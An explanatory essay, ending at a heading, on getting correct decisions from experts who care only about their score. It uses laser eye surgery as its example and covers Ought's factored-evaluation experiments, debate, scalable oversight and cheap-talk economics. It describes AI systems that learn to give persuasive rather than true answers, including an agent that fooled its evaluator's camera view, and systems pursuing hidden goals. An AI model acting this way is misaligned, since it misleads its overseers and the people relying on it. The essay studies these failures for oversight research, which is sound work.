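# Getting correct decisions from experts who do not care about truth

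## The question and the example used throughout

People often have to act on questions they cannot answer themselves, so they ask someone who knows more, such as a doctor, a lawyer or, more recently, an AI system. This can lead to what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hands work to another (the agent) who has aims of their own. The problem is worst when the principal cannot tell good work from bad even after seeing it finished. Since the late 2010s some AI researchers have studied that case closely, because they expect to train systems whose answers no human can check.

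*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the annotated slides of a talk by the founder of the research non-profit Ought, uses an everyday example. You wear glasses and wonder whether to get laser eye surgery (LASIK) instead. A good answer depends on facts, such as the operation's risks and price, and also on your preferences and how you weigh different kinds of reasons. Doctors know the medicine, and former patients know what the operation was like. Now suppose that all of these people care only about the score you give their answer, and not about how things turn out for you. The score might be a payment for a human or a reward signal in training for an AI system.

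Two experts answer your question. One advises against LASIK, saying the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. The other recommends it, saying it will pay for itself over ten years in avoided costs and saved time. Both answers sound sensible, and you don't know enough about LASIK or the experts to decide who deserves the money.

Ought asks whether you can arrange incentives so that these experts are "as helpful as experts intrinsically motivated to help you". The judge is the person who must make the decision and who assigns the score. An expert is any human or machine that knows much more about the question than the judge.

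Let u(a) be how well answer a would serve you, and let s(a) be the score an expert can expect from you for giving it, after whatever procedure you use to decide. An expert who cares about you gives the answer with the highest u, while one who cares only about the score gives the answer with the highest s. You want a procedure under which the answer with the highest s also has a u close to the maximum. The two functions can otherwise differ a good deal.

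If you could work out u(a) for any answer you were given, you could solve the problem by paying the expert exactly that amount. The expert would still be useful, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of a Sudoku, where anyone can confirm a solution that they could not have produced. The surgery question is harder because you cannot work out u(a) even after you are given the answer.

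Four conditions make this hard. The experts' incentives are misaligned, since an expert who confidently recommends surgery earns your score whether or not surgery suits you. You have little time, perhaps an evening, and a medical education takes years. The domain is too complex for you to check. You can read a complication rate, but you can't tell whether the study behind it applies to eyes like yours. Finally, your decision must be nearly as good as the one a well-informed friend would make for you, because a way of deciding that only slightly beats a coin toss is little use when your eyesight is at stake.

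Ought's talk explicitly describes the incentives and the judge's inability to check, and it sets the standard of help by comparison with an expert who cares. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, is the clearest source for the time limit and a numerical standard. It describes their research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the experts' arguments and decide. They chose 90% partly for convenience, since it required a clear advantage for honesty and they could measure it faster than they could run statistical comparisons against baselines.

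### Tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not

You can successfully delegate many tasks to experts who care only about their score. Ought's examples are winning a game of Go, increasing a company's revenue and convincing a man called Bob to buy a book. In each case you can look at the outcome, such as the territory on the board or whether Bob bought the book, and pay the expert accordingly.

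Small changes to the wording turn these into what Ought calls open-ended tasks, such as "Design a great board game," "Increase the value that the company creates for society," and "Find a book that will help Bob." A large part of the work is figuring out what success would be, and the answer depends on whose preferences count. The danger is that people delegate the checkable task when they wanted the open-ended one. Ought's example is Facebook's news feed, which optimizes for things like time spent on the page because nobody has a measure of what the feed is worth to the person scrolling.

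The surgery question is open-ended in this sense, and neither of the obvious ways to check an answer works. The outcome may take years to show, and even then you won't know how those years would have gone with glasses. You also can't rely on inspecting the expert's reasoning, because you went to an expert for knowledge and context that you lack.

Some related questions are easy, however. Suppose you ask which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts on LASIK discuss. One expert replies "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and another "fraud, cancer risk". You can read the posts and pay for the better summary. Ought hoped to use questions like this one to answer the main question, through a scheme it called factored evaluation, in which the judge settles a hard question by asking the experts easier subquestions.

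To test any such scheme, an experimenter needs the ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of what the experts tell the judge. In an experiment with film reviews, Ought (2020) counted a claim about a review as true if an expert who had read the whole review gave it at least a 90% chance of being true, and as false if that expert gave it at most a 10% chance. The OpenAI team used physics puzzles and looked for ones with a single clearly right answer.

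The ground truth for "should I have the operation?" is much less obvious. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes that the correct answer is the one you would give if somebody had pointed out your biases, you had access to all the knowledge in the world, and you could think for as long as you liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The essay concedes that the concept may not be well defined for real people, and in any case nobody can run the procedure.

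The reading questions and physics puzzles in the experiments resemble the factual side of the surgery decision, such as how often complications occur, but not the side that depends on what you want. Ought acknowledged this. For simplicity, it started with questions that have right and wrong answers, and it planned to move later to questions about what people should do or would like to do.

### Where the question came from

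The question in this form is recent, and a small group of people developed it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published *AI Safety via Debate*, which proposed that two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) states the assumption behind proposals of this kind, that identifying or criticizing a correct answer is easier than generating one. The paper adds that judging a criticism can also be difficult, and that a criticism of the criticism may then help.

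Beth Barnes, who led much of the later work at OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that Irving came up with debate and Christiano came up with a closely related method, iterated distillation and amplification (Filan, 2021). In that method, a model learns to imitate a person who can pass sub-questions to copies of themselves, then learns to imitate the whole team, and so on.

In February 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* called for experiments with people standing in for AI systems, because machine learning systems could not yet hold the necessary conversations. Ought was already working this way, and in March it turned to factored evaluation. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, gave the eye-surgery talk in June at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and Ought (2019) published the edited version on 1 August. By October, Ought described its whole mission as handing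 open-ended thinking to experts "who are only trying to optimize clear feedback signals".

Christiano, who sat on Ought's board and donated to it, wrote a post in support that year and stated the problem from the principal's side. A principal wants experts to work on hard problems, but the work is too complex for the principal to judge. Can the principal divide the evaluation into smaller pieces, delegate them to other experts, and reward good work on those pieces in the same way?

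The OpenAI team, called "Reflection-Humans", consisted mainly of Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. Barnes and colleagues say they were looking for mechanisms that let an evaluator get correct and helpful answers from experts without being an expert in the subject. Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters.

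Christiano was involved in the debate paper, Ought and the OpenAI team, and Barnes gave Ought regular feedback on its experiments. Ought and OpenAI therefore did not independently arrive at the same way of posing the question.

### Why it bears on AI training

The question would matter even without computers. Ought gives the example of donors who fund cancer research and want to rule out dead ends quickly. The researchers want that too, but they also want to look impressive, publish papers and advance their careers. The donors therefore get less than they paid for, even though nobody means any harm.

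AI researchers became interested in this question because such experts resemble the systems they train. In one common kind of training, a model produces answers, a person (or a second model trained to imitate the person's judgments) scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whether an answer is true affects this process only through the score, so the model becomes more likely to give true answers if the person reliably scores them higher, but tends toward fluent and confident answers if the person favors those.

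Barnes and colleagues argue that paying a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson will encourage lazy and incorrect answers. They expect the same of an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics and a reward based on human evaluations. They also cite a small-scale case where something similar had already happened: an agent in a 3D simulator learned the wrong behavior because it looked right in the 2D clip that the human evaluator was watching.

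An AI system can resemble an expert who does not care about truth without intending to deceive anyone. As *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out, a system that learns from people's judgments may never distinguish a true answer from one that people rate highly. Such a system would be a clearer example of indifference to truth than most human experts, who usually care at least somewhat about being right.

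Researchers still have this worry about systems newer than the ones that prompted it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal start from almost the same picture in experiments on models as recent as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in 2026. They argue that rewarding an expert for how good the answer looks to a non-expert gives the expert a reason to be as persuasive as possible. On small tasks, persuasive answers are often also good ones, but this becomes less true as the task grows and the non-expert runs short of time and attention.

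Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check directly. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on work at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, calls it "a somewhat vague term" and narrows it to getting language models to answer, reliably and correctly, factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. The speaker accepts that some questions will stay unresolved, as long as the answers that do emerge are trustworthy. A patient deciding about surgery has less freedom to leave the question open, because doing so means keeping the glasses, which is one of the two answers.

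If the resemblance holds, experiments on people can inform the training of machines. Barnes and colleagues hoped that any mechanism that made human experts helpful could also be used to train AI, and they took failure with humans as a sign that training would be difficult too. They gave more weight to failures than to successes, and warned that a method that survives every trick human experts can think of might still fail against a system that argues better than any human.

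The resemblance also has limits. Human experts differ widely in what they know, and they want other things besides money. Stuhlmüller told his audience that treating an expert as a pure score-maximizer was a good starting point, but that he expected to need further assumptions in the end. Christiano cautioned that his own version of the analogy describes the best case, in which training produces a system that behaves like an expert pursuing the reward. Training might instead accidentally produce a system with some other goal that happened to earn high scores during training. Ought lists this among the "inner alignment problems" and sets it aside. Even a well-designed scoring rule cannot be relied on to fix it, because a score gives an expert a reason to be helpful only if the expert wants the score.

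## Experts who do not care about truth

What you can learn from a self-interested expert depends on what the expert wants. Suppose a surgeon has examined your eyes, and only the surgeon knows whether LASIK would suit you. Economists call your suitability for LASIK the "state" and describe the surgeon's motives by how the surgeon's payoff depends on the state and your decision.

A loyal surgeon has the same payoff as you, and wants you to have the operation only if it suits you. A biased surgeon also wants a decision that fits your eyes, but will push for the operation in some borderline cases. An indifferent surgeon cares only about collecting a fee for each operation, so their payoff depends on your decision but not on the state. An opposed surgeon gains whenever you lose, and wants you to have the operation exactly when it would be a mistake. The experts in Ought's question are indifferent,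 because they care only about the score you give them.

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes liars from bullshitters. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever serves their purpose and doesn't care whether it is true. The opposed surgeon is a liar. The indifferent surgeon is a bullshitter, who will tell you the truth if it sells the operation. An indifferent expert may not know the truth, since they have no reason of their own to find it out. The models below assume that the expert knows the state, which makes the judge's task easier.

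A liar can be more useful than a bullshitter. *The Greedy Doctor Problem*, a blog post about a doctor who values a patient's health only as a source of income, points out that a doctor who always reports the opposite of the truth is about as useful as an honest one, because you can do the reverse of what they recommend once you notice the pattern. A clever opponent would therefore not lie consistently. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state more generally that when an expert's and a listener's interests are exactly opposed, the listener does no better than if the expert's messages had nothing to do with the true state of the world and the listener ignored them.

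Real experts seldom fit one type. Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* discusses cases where both people know that only one of them is an expert, and the expert's interests differ enough from the other person's to give some reason for doubt. In one example, a doctor wants a patient to accept that a bad outcome was one of those things that happen. The doctor may not be trying to deceive anyone, and may inform the patient along the way, but informing the patient isn't the purpose.

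People who design procedures for getting advice often assume the worst, because you usually don't know what kind of expert you have. Ought wanted to assume as little as possible about the experts so that its methods would work for many kinds of people and machines. A procedure can also create opponents, as in a debate, where the expert who has to defend the wrong answer wins exactly when you make a mistake, whether or not they care about the truth.

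However, if you assume that a lone expert is your opponent, the sensible response is to ignore them, and you lose good advice if they are in fact only a little biased. The standard economic model of biased advice lets you calculate how much you lose.

### An expert with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what economists now call cheap talk, which is communication that does not directly affect anyone's payoff and that the listener cannot verify. In the simplest version of the model, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expert sees θ and sends you a message, and you then choose a number a. Your payoff is −(a − θ)², so you want a to equal θ. The expert's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², so they want a to equal θ + b. The number b is the expert's bias, which you know.

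An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of an interest rate adviser who agrees with the decision maker that a weaker economy calls for a bigger rate cut, but always wants a slightly bigger cut than the decision maker does. The adviser can't credibly report the exact state of the economy. If the decision maker believed every report, the adviser would exaggerate the weakness by just enough to get the cut they wanted. If the decision maker subtracted that amount from every report, the adviser would exaggerate by more.

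Vague statements can be stable even when exact ones aren't. Suppose the expert says only "low", "middle" or "high", and each word covers an interval of states. When you hear a word, you choose the midpoint of its interval, because that is your best guess. For this to be stable, an expert who sees a state on the boundary between two intervals must not care which of the two words they use. Otherwise experts on one side of the boundary would switch words.

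Let the boundary be at t, with an interval of length L₁ below it and one of length L₂ above it. Your two possible choices are t − L₁/2 and t + L₂/2, and the expert's favorite is t + b. The expert is indifferent if the two choices are equally far from t + b:

b + L₁/2 = L₂/2 − b, which gives L₂ = L₁ + 4b.

Each interval must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4b. An expert with an upward bias is tempted to use the higher word. To remove that temptation, the higher word must cover a wide enough interval that it leads to a higher choice than the expert wants near the boundary.

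Now let b = 1/20, so that each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals have lengths L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so L is about 0.13 and the boundaries are at about 0.13 and 0.47. To check the first boundary, note that an expert who sees θ = 0.133 would like you to choose 0.183, which is equally far from your choices after "low" (0.067) and "middle" (0.300). A fourth interval won't fit, because even if the first had no length, the other three would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

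In general, N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table shows the most informative arrangement for several biases and the average squared error of your decision.

| Bias b | Number of intervals | Boundaries | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
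| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

An expert whose bias is a quarter or more can't credibly tell you even whether the state is high or low, although you both still want a higher choice when the state is higher.

The table also shows that if you treat an expert with b = 0.05 as an opponent and ignore them, your average squared error is 0.083, about five times what it would be if you listened. Letting the expert decide would be better still, because they would always choose θ + b, which gives a squared error of b², or 0.0025. In this model, letting the expert decide is better than interpreting their messages whenever those messages could tell you anything. But once b passes about 0.29, letting them decide is worse than ignoring them, so if you don't know b, you can't tell which of the two to do.

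A patient with one evening to decide is unlikely to know b. The model also requires you to know how likely each state was to begin with and what this particular expert means by "high". Babbling is always a possible outcome, since an expert you ignore has no reason to say anything informative, and you are right to ignore an expert who says nothing informative. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel showed that both sides expect to do best in the arrangement with the most intervals, and that in this arrangement the listener does better as the two sides' preferences get closer. People who work together for years might settle on that arrangement, but a patient meeting a surgeon for the first time has had no chance to.

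Reading up on the subject beforehand may help less than you would hope. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) found that with squared losses like the ones above, giving the listener some imperfect information of their own can make the expert's messages less informative.

People seem to be somewhat more honest than the model predicts. In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, people conveyed less information as their interests diverged, as the model predicts, and average payoffs came close to those in the most informative arrangement. But the participants who played the expert consistently revealed more than they would have if they cared only about their payoff. This is mildly good news for patients, but I would not expect it to carry over automatically to an AI system trained to maximize a score.

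### An expert who cares only about your decision

A biased expert still wants your decision to depend partly on the truth. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies experts who don't care about the truth at all. Its examples include politicians who want to be elected and salespeople who want the higher commission. In its model, you know what the expert wants, and the expert's payoff depends only on what you do.

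Every message that such an expert uses must then give them the same average payoff. If one message had a higher average payoff than the others, they would send it in every state, and you would learn nothing from it.

If a surgeon earns a fee only when you have the operation, they will always send whichever message makes you most likely to have it. Lipnowski and Ravid show that when there is a single proposal to accept or reject, neither side can do better than with no communication. To learn anything useful from the surgeon, you would have to change the situation, for instance by tying their pay to how accurate the advice turns out to be.

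You can learn more when there are more options. In Lipnowski and Ravid's main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, and the lawmaker initially thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. He is willing to pass a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank gets 2 if he passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1 and 0 if he does nothing, regardless of which reform is good.

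If the lawmaker trusted every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. It can be credible only if that recommendation is less informative. It therefore recommends reform 2 whenever reform 2 is good, but also one-third of the time when reform 1 is good, and recommends reform 1 otherwise. When the lawmaker hears "reform 2", he is 75% sure that reform 2 is good, which makes him indifferent between passing it and not passing it, and he passes it half the time. When he hears "reform 1", he knows that reform 1 is good and passes it. Both recommendations earn the think tank 1 on average, so it has no reason to change.

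The lawmaker gains only a little from the think tank's advice. In *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games*, Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023) give him a payoff of 4 for passing the good reform, 0 for passing the bad one and 3 for keeping the status quo. With these payoffs, the advice raises his average payoff from 3 to about 3.33, while a loyal adviser would raise it to 4.

Experts can be more helpful when they don't mind which option you choose. Lipnowski and Ravid consider a seller with several products that look equally promising to the buyer. The seller wants to sell something but doesn't care which product it is, so he can credibly tell the buyer which is best. They also consider a broker who earns a fee on every trade, whether the investor buys or sells. The broker can credibly say whether the investor's ideal holding is above or below a certain level, because either answer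 leads to the same expected amount of trading.

An expert who earns the same score for a convincing yes as for a convincing no is in a similar position to the seller. Being honest doesn't lower their score, but they have no strong reason to be honest either. They may choose an answer just because it is easier to defend or because you were hoping for it.

Building on work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, Lipnowski and Ravid also prove more generally that whenever there are three or more possible states, an expert who doesn't care about the truth can tell you something true about the state. However, what you learn may not change your decision.

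These results are fragile because they depend on the expert being exactly indifferent between messages. Steg and colleagues studied what happens when the expert's preferences shift to depend slightly on the state. In the think tank example, the only outcomes that can survive a typical small shift are the one where the lawmaker learns nothing and the one that is best for the think tank, which survives only some shifts. Steg and colleagues also report a result by Diehl and Kuzmics (2021) for the class of games that Chakraborty and Harbaugh had studied. When the listener is unsure of the expert's preferences, no outcome in which advice influences the decision survives. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, gave the expert small private quirks and found that persuasion becomes impossible in all but exceptional cases, as long as the expert's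 preferences are statistically independent of the listener's.

The judge therefore needs to know the expert's motives very precisely, but a patient who has just met a surgeon doesn't know the surgeon's motives that well. The lawmaker also has to work out that a recommendation of reform 2 means 75%, and then choose at random in exactly the right proportion. With many states and options, the calculation may take too long even for a computer. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) that even approximating the best possible outcome of cheap talk is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

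### Statements you can verify

It is much easier to get correct decisions from these experts if they can prove what they say. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines a game with verifiable information as one where, for each state, the expert has a message they can send only in that state. An audited complication rate is close to this, since a clinic with a rate of 4% can't produce an audit showing 1%, though it can still refuse to show you the audit.

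Suppose clinics have complication rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5%, all equally likely, and every clinic wants you to think its rate is low. If no clinic published its rate, you would guess 3% for each. The clinics with 1% and 2% would then gain by publishing. That leaves the clinics with 3, 4 and 5%, so you would now guess 4% for a clinic that stays silent, and the 3% clinic would publish. Your guess for the remaining two would be 4.5%, so the 4% clinic would publish too. Only the 5% clinic has nothing to gain from publishing, so you can infer its rate even if it stays silent.

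Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this kind of situation in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, experts can leave things out but can't say anything false. A sceptical listener assumes that whatever an expert leaves out is as bad for the expert's case as it could be, which is enough to get the truth even from an expert who doesn't care about it. This listener does much better than one who distrusts the expert and ignores everything they say.

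However, the sceptical listener has to know what the expert could have shown them. A patient who has never heard that some people need a second operation won't notice when the clinic doesn't mention how many do. The listener also has to know which way the expert wants to push them, and whether the expert has the information. If some clinics have never had an audit, a clinic may be silent because it has no figures, so the patient can't be sure that it is hiding bad ones.

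Competition can make up for some of this. Milgrom and Roberts showed that if the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a naive listener can reach the decision they would have made with full information. Suppose a surgeon profits if you have the operation and an optician profits if you keep your glasses. The surgeon will show you every fact in favor of operating, and the optician will show you every fact against it. You don't have to notice what one leaves out, because the other will tell you. In general, this works only if, whenever you are about to make the wrong decision, at least one expert prefers the right one and can prove the facts that support it.

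This is probably the most encouraging result in the economic theory for a judge who knows little, and people who propose debate between AI systems have a similar hope. But the judge still has to understand the evidence both sides present and weigh it correctly. If the surgeon shows you a genuine study of patients with healthier eyes than yours, the optician can tell you that it doesn't apply, but you then have to judge that claim too, and it may be no easier to judge than the first.

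### Two biased experts and no proof

In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), Marco Battaglini found that two experts can sometimes reveal everything they know about a decision with more than one dimension, even if you can't verify what they say. Lipnowski and Ravid cite the paper as an application of trading one dimension off against another, the same idea that makes credible some advice from an expert who does not care about truth.

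Suppose you have decided to have surgery and must choose how strong a correction to get and how many follow-up visits to book. Two doctors have examined you and know the best answer to both questions. The surgeon wants a stronger correction than is good for you but doesn't care how many visits you book. The doctor who runs the follow-up clinic wants you to book too many visits but doesn't care how strong the correction is. You can get the truth by asking the surgeon about the visits and the other doctor about the correction. Each is willing to answer that question truthfully, however large their bias on the other one.

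Battaglini showed that such questions exist even if both experts have a stake in both dimensions. If the surgeon wants one unit more of each than you do, you can ask a question whose answer only moves your decision along a line at right angles to that bias, giving you more correction and correspondingly fewer visits, or the reverse. With squared losses, the point on that line closest to what the surgeon wants is also the best one for you, so the surgeon has no reason to misreport it. You then ask the other expert a question chosen the same way. As long as the two biases don't lie along the same line, you can work out exactly what to do from the two answers.

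This only works if the judge knows the direction of each expert's bias very accurately. If the judge's question to the surgeon is off by 10 degrees and the other expert is honest, the surgeon will shift their answer by about 17% of the size of their bias. This hardly matters when the bias is small, but the result is remarkable mainly because it covers very large biases. The judge also needs to be sure that the experts aren't coordinating their answers, since together they could lead the judge to a choice they both prefer.

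The method doesn't help with the original question of whether to have LASIK. A choice between yes and no has only one dimension, so any two experts' biases lie along the same line, and there is no question on which either expert is neutral.

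## A judge with little time

In Milgrom and Roberts's model of competing experts, the surgeon and the optician between them show you every relevant fact, and you take them all into account. The model puts no limit on how much there is to read. A real patient might have three hours, but working through the trials of LASIK, the disputes about those trials and the medicine behind them could take years.

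How short of time a judge is depends on what fraction of the full case their budget for the decision would cover. The budget includes how much they can read, how many questions they can ask and how long they can think. In one experiment, Ought showed some judges at most 400 characters from a film review that might run to 5,000, or 8% of it. A patient with three hours for a subject that takes 5,000 hours to learn has 0.06% of the time needed.

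More time would prevent some judges' mistakes but not others'. The judges in Ought's experiments could have read the whole review in a few minutes, and Ought forbade this only to keep them less informed than the experts. A patient could in principle spend ten years becoming an eye surgeon. But a given person might never follow some arguments, however long they studied. Ought planned to work up to that case by giving the experts first an article the judge had not read, then whole books, then all of Google, and finally concepts that no judge could learn in a reasonable time.

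A judge with too little time could share the work with others. Twenty people with three hours each have sixty hours in total, although none of them knows everything the others have learned. Sharing could even help a judge who would never understand the whole argument, but only if that judge can understand each piece.

### When checking is cheaper than finding

A finished Sudoku has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. To check it, you confirm that it keeps the printed clues and that each of these 27 groups contains every digit from 1 to 9. This takes a few minutes however hard the puzzle was to solve, and you don't need to know how the solver did it. You could also give each group to a different person, who wouldn't need to see the rest of the grid.

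Now suppose the solver says the puzzle has no solution. There is no grid to inspect, so you would have to follow the solver through every dead end or search for yourself. Similarly, a LASIK expert who says that a trial reported a certain complication can show you the page, but one who says that no trial has ever reported it is asking you to trust their search. An overall recommendation is closer to the second claim, because one fact the expert left out could overturn it.

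Checking an answer can also be much easier than checking the reasoning behind it. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in which programmers took ten-minute turns at problems from Project Euler, a website that confirms at once whether a numerical answer is right. A chain of 41 people failed to solve one of the problems, probably because of a single wrong line of code that no one fixed. To find it, a programmer had to understand both the problem and the program within ten minutes.

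Ought originally asked its participants to find answers by splitting up the work. A typical task was to list all the nouns in a sentence. Ought later had participants split up the evaluation instead, so they judged whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to the noun question. Ease of checking was not the only reason for the change. Experts who can already produce good answers should just produce them, and comparing two answers gives the measure of better and worse that AI training needs.

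### Splitting up the evaluation

Factored evaluation of the surgery question begins with the two answers you already have, one for the operation and one against it. Since you can't choose between them, you ask the smaller question of which factors to consider. The experts disagree about this too. In Ought's example, one list of factors begins with fraud and mutations and the other with appearance and effectiveness.

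You may not be able to choose between the lists either, so a new judge makes that choice. This judge sees only the question about factors and the two lists. The judge asks what the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss and what the most recent clinical trial mentions, and the experts again give competing answers. Another new judge gets the Reddit question, reads the posts and picks the answer that matches them. The splitting stops there because this judge can decide directly.

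The results then go to the judge who was comparing lists, who now has an accurate account of the posts and the trial and uses it to choose the better list. You receive that list and ask how surgery and glasses compare on each factor, and then which decision follows from the comparison. New judges settle those questions in the same way. Finally, you choose yes or no and reward the expert who gave that answer.

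Nobody in this process has to consider the whole case at once. The process is also supposed to reward honesty at every level. An expert who misdescribes the Reddit posts will lose, because the judge can read them. If experts therefore describe the posts correctly, the judge one level up has true information, and an expert who offers that judge a bad list of factors will also lose. The same argument applies at each level up to the original question. The argument fails if a judge would choose wrongly even with true answers to every subquestion, or if nobody can think of subquestions that would settle the matter.

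The number of judges grows quickly. If each judge asks six questions and the splitting goes three levels deep, the full tree needs 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges. You can avoid most of this work if you only need to examine the answers that the experts still dispute. Following one line of dispute from top to bottom takes four judges, but you depend on the honest expert to pick a line where the other has cheated. Debate between experts relies on a similar shortcut.

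### Ought's experiments with readers

In 2019, Ought tried factored evaluation with questions such as what the author of a Pitchfork album review thought of the album. Judges could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly, and the other, whom Ought called malicious, tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. A judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Each question went to a different judge, who chose between the two experts' answers under the same rules.

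The experts could lie about anything except the quotations and their positions in the text. This gave the judges some of the verifiable evidence that Milgrom and Roberts's results depend on. Even so, Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to be reliable on these questions.

One difficulty was knowing what to ask. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as participants tried to win, but many of the participants' strategies suited only the rules of the game and Pitchfork reviews. Ought's own staff also found it hard to come up with good strategies. One proposal was to ask the experts what procedure the judge should use to compare the answers, and then follow the winning procedure. Another was to ask them how likely each answer was to be right and which parts of it were likely to mislead. Ought thought these ideas were promising but that none was sufficient on its own.

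The trees also became very large. Ought reported an extreme case in which 22 participants worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching an answer at the top of the tree. Although each judge read very little, the group spent far longer than anyone would need to read an album review. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path, and each yielded to the other's answers everywhere else. It also began having several people do the same small task and vote, because even skilled participants sometimes misread a question.

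In the film-review experiment that followed, Ought had experts write out the whole argument in advance, so that judges no longer had to think of questions. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

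A judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. Some judged a subclaim from the quotations, while others judged the main claim from the subclaims, which they had to assume were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgments. Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw the claim with no evidence, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When Ought made them choose, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. At depth 1, quotations supported the main claim directly. At depth 2, subclaims linked the quotations to the main claim, and judges had an average of 4.2 steps to judge.

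At depth 2, with the settings that Ought chose after seeing the data, judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 10 out of 11, or 0.91. Recall, the share of true claims accepted, was 10 out of 24, or 0.42. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct, including rejections, was 34 out of 49, or 0.69. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

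Ought cared most about precision, because it wanted to avoid accepting false claims. But the high figure depended heavily on how Ought combined the judgments on each step. The table gives its results for several rules at depth 2. The 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate any judge gave, so the rule in the top row rejects a step if even one judge thinks it very unlikely.

| A step passes if | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
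|---|---|---|---|
| the 1st percentile of estimates is above 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| the 1st percentile is above 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| the 25th percentile is above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| the median is above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Even if the rule had been chosen in advance, the 95% confidence interval for 10 correct out of 11 would be wide, from about 59% to almost 100%. Because the rule was chosen afterwards, the true figure is even more uncertain. The subclaims may not have helped. At depth 1, the best settings gave a precision of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.65, and Ought said its results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly.

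Low recall is a serious problem for a patient, who can't leave the question open. If the argument for surgery fails, you have learned that it didn't convince the judges, not that you should keep your glasses. The OpenAI team's 90% target is more like a target for accuracy than for precision, and 0.69 is far below it.

### Why the judges made mistakes

Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one of the looser rules. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim, that a film was about high-school activists, was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The full review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults. It mentioned, for instance, that one of them had graduated from college. But the clues were scattered, and the opposing expert couldn't fit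 them into a 200-character quotation.

Eight of the nine arguments also contained steps that were still too complicated. In one, a reviewer was excited that a film was spreading despite a ban in China, and the film also made political points. The expert claimed that the reviewer was glad the film's political message was spreading, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. Each subclaim sounded relevant, and judges missed that the conclusion didn't follow from them. The opposing expert couldn't point this out, because they could reply only with quotations.

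Some true claims failed because their evidence was spread too thinly for a few short quotations to convey. For example, a reviewer can show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without ever using the word. Ought thought that bigger trees would help in such cases. It also found that mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments had contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 failures of true claims.

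The experiment may have been an easier test of the method than real questions would be. Each expert chose the claim they argued for, and had instructions to choose claims that suited a tree of this size. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. Some judges had also seen other steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded the judgments of people who said it had affected them.

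In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) called the method brittle in its form at the time, even for arguments of one to five steps. A commenter, Wei Dai, later found nothing more recent and asked what had happened to the planned follow-up experiments.

### How errors grow with the number of steps

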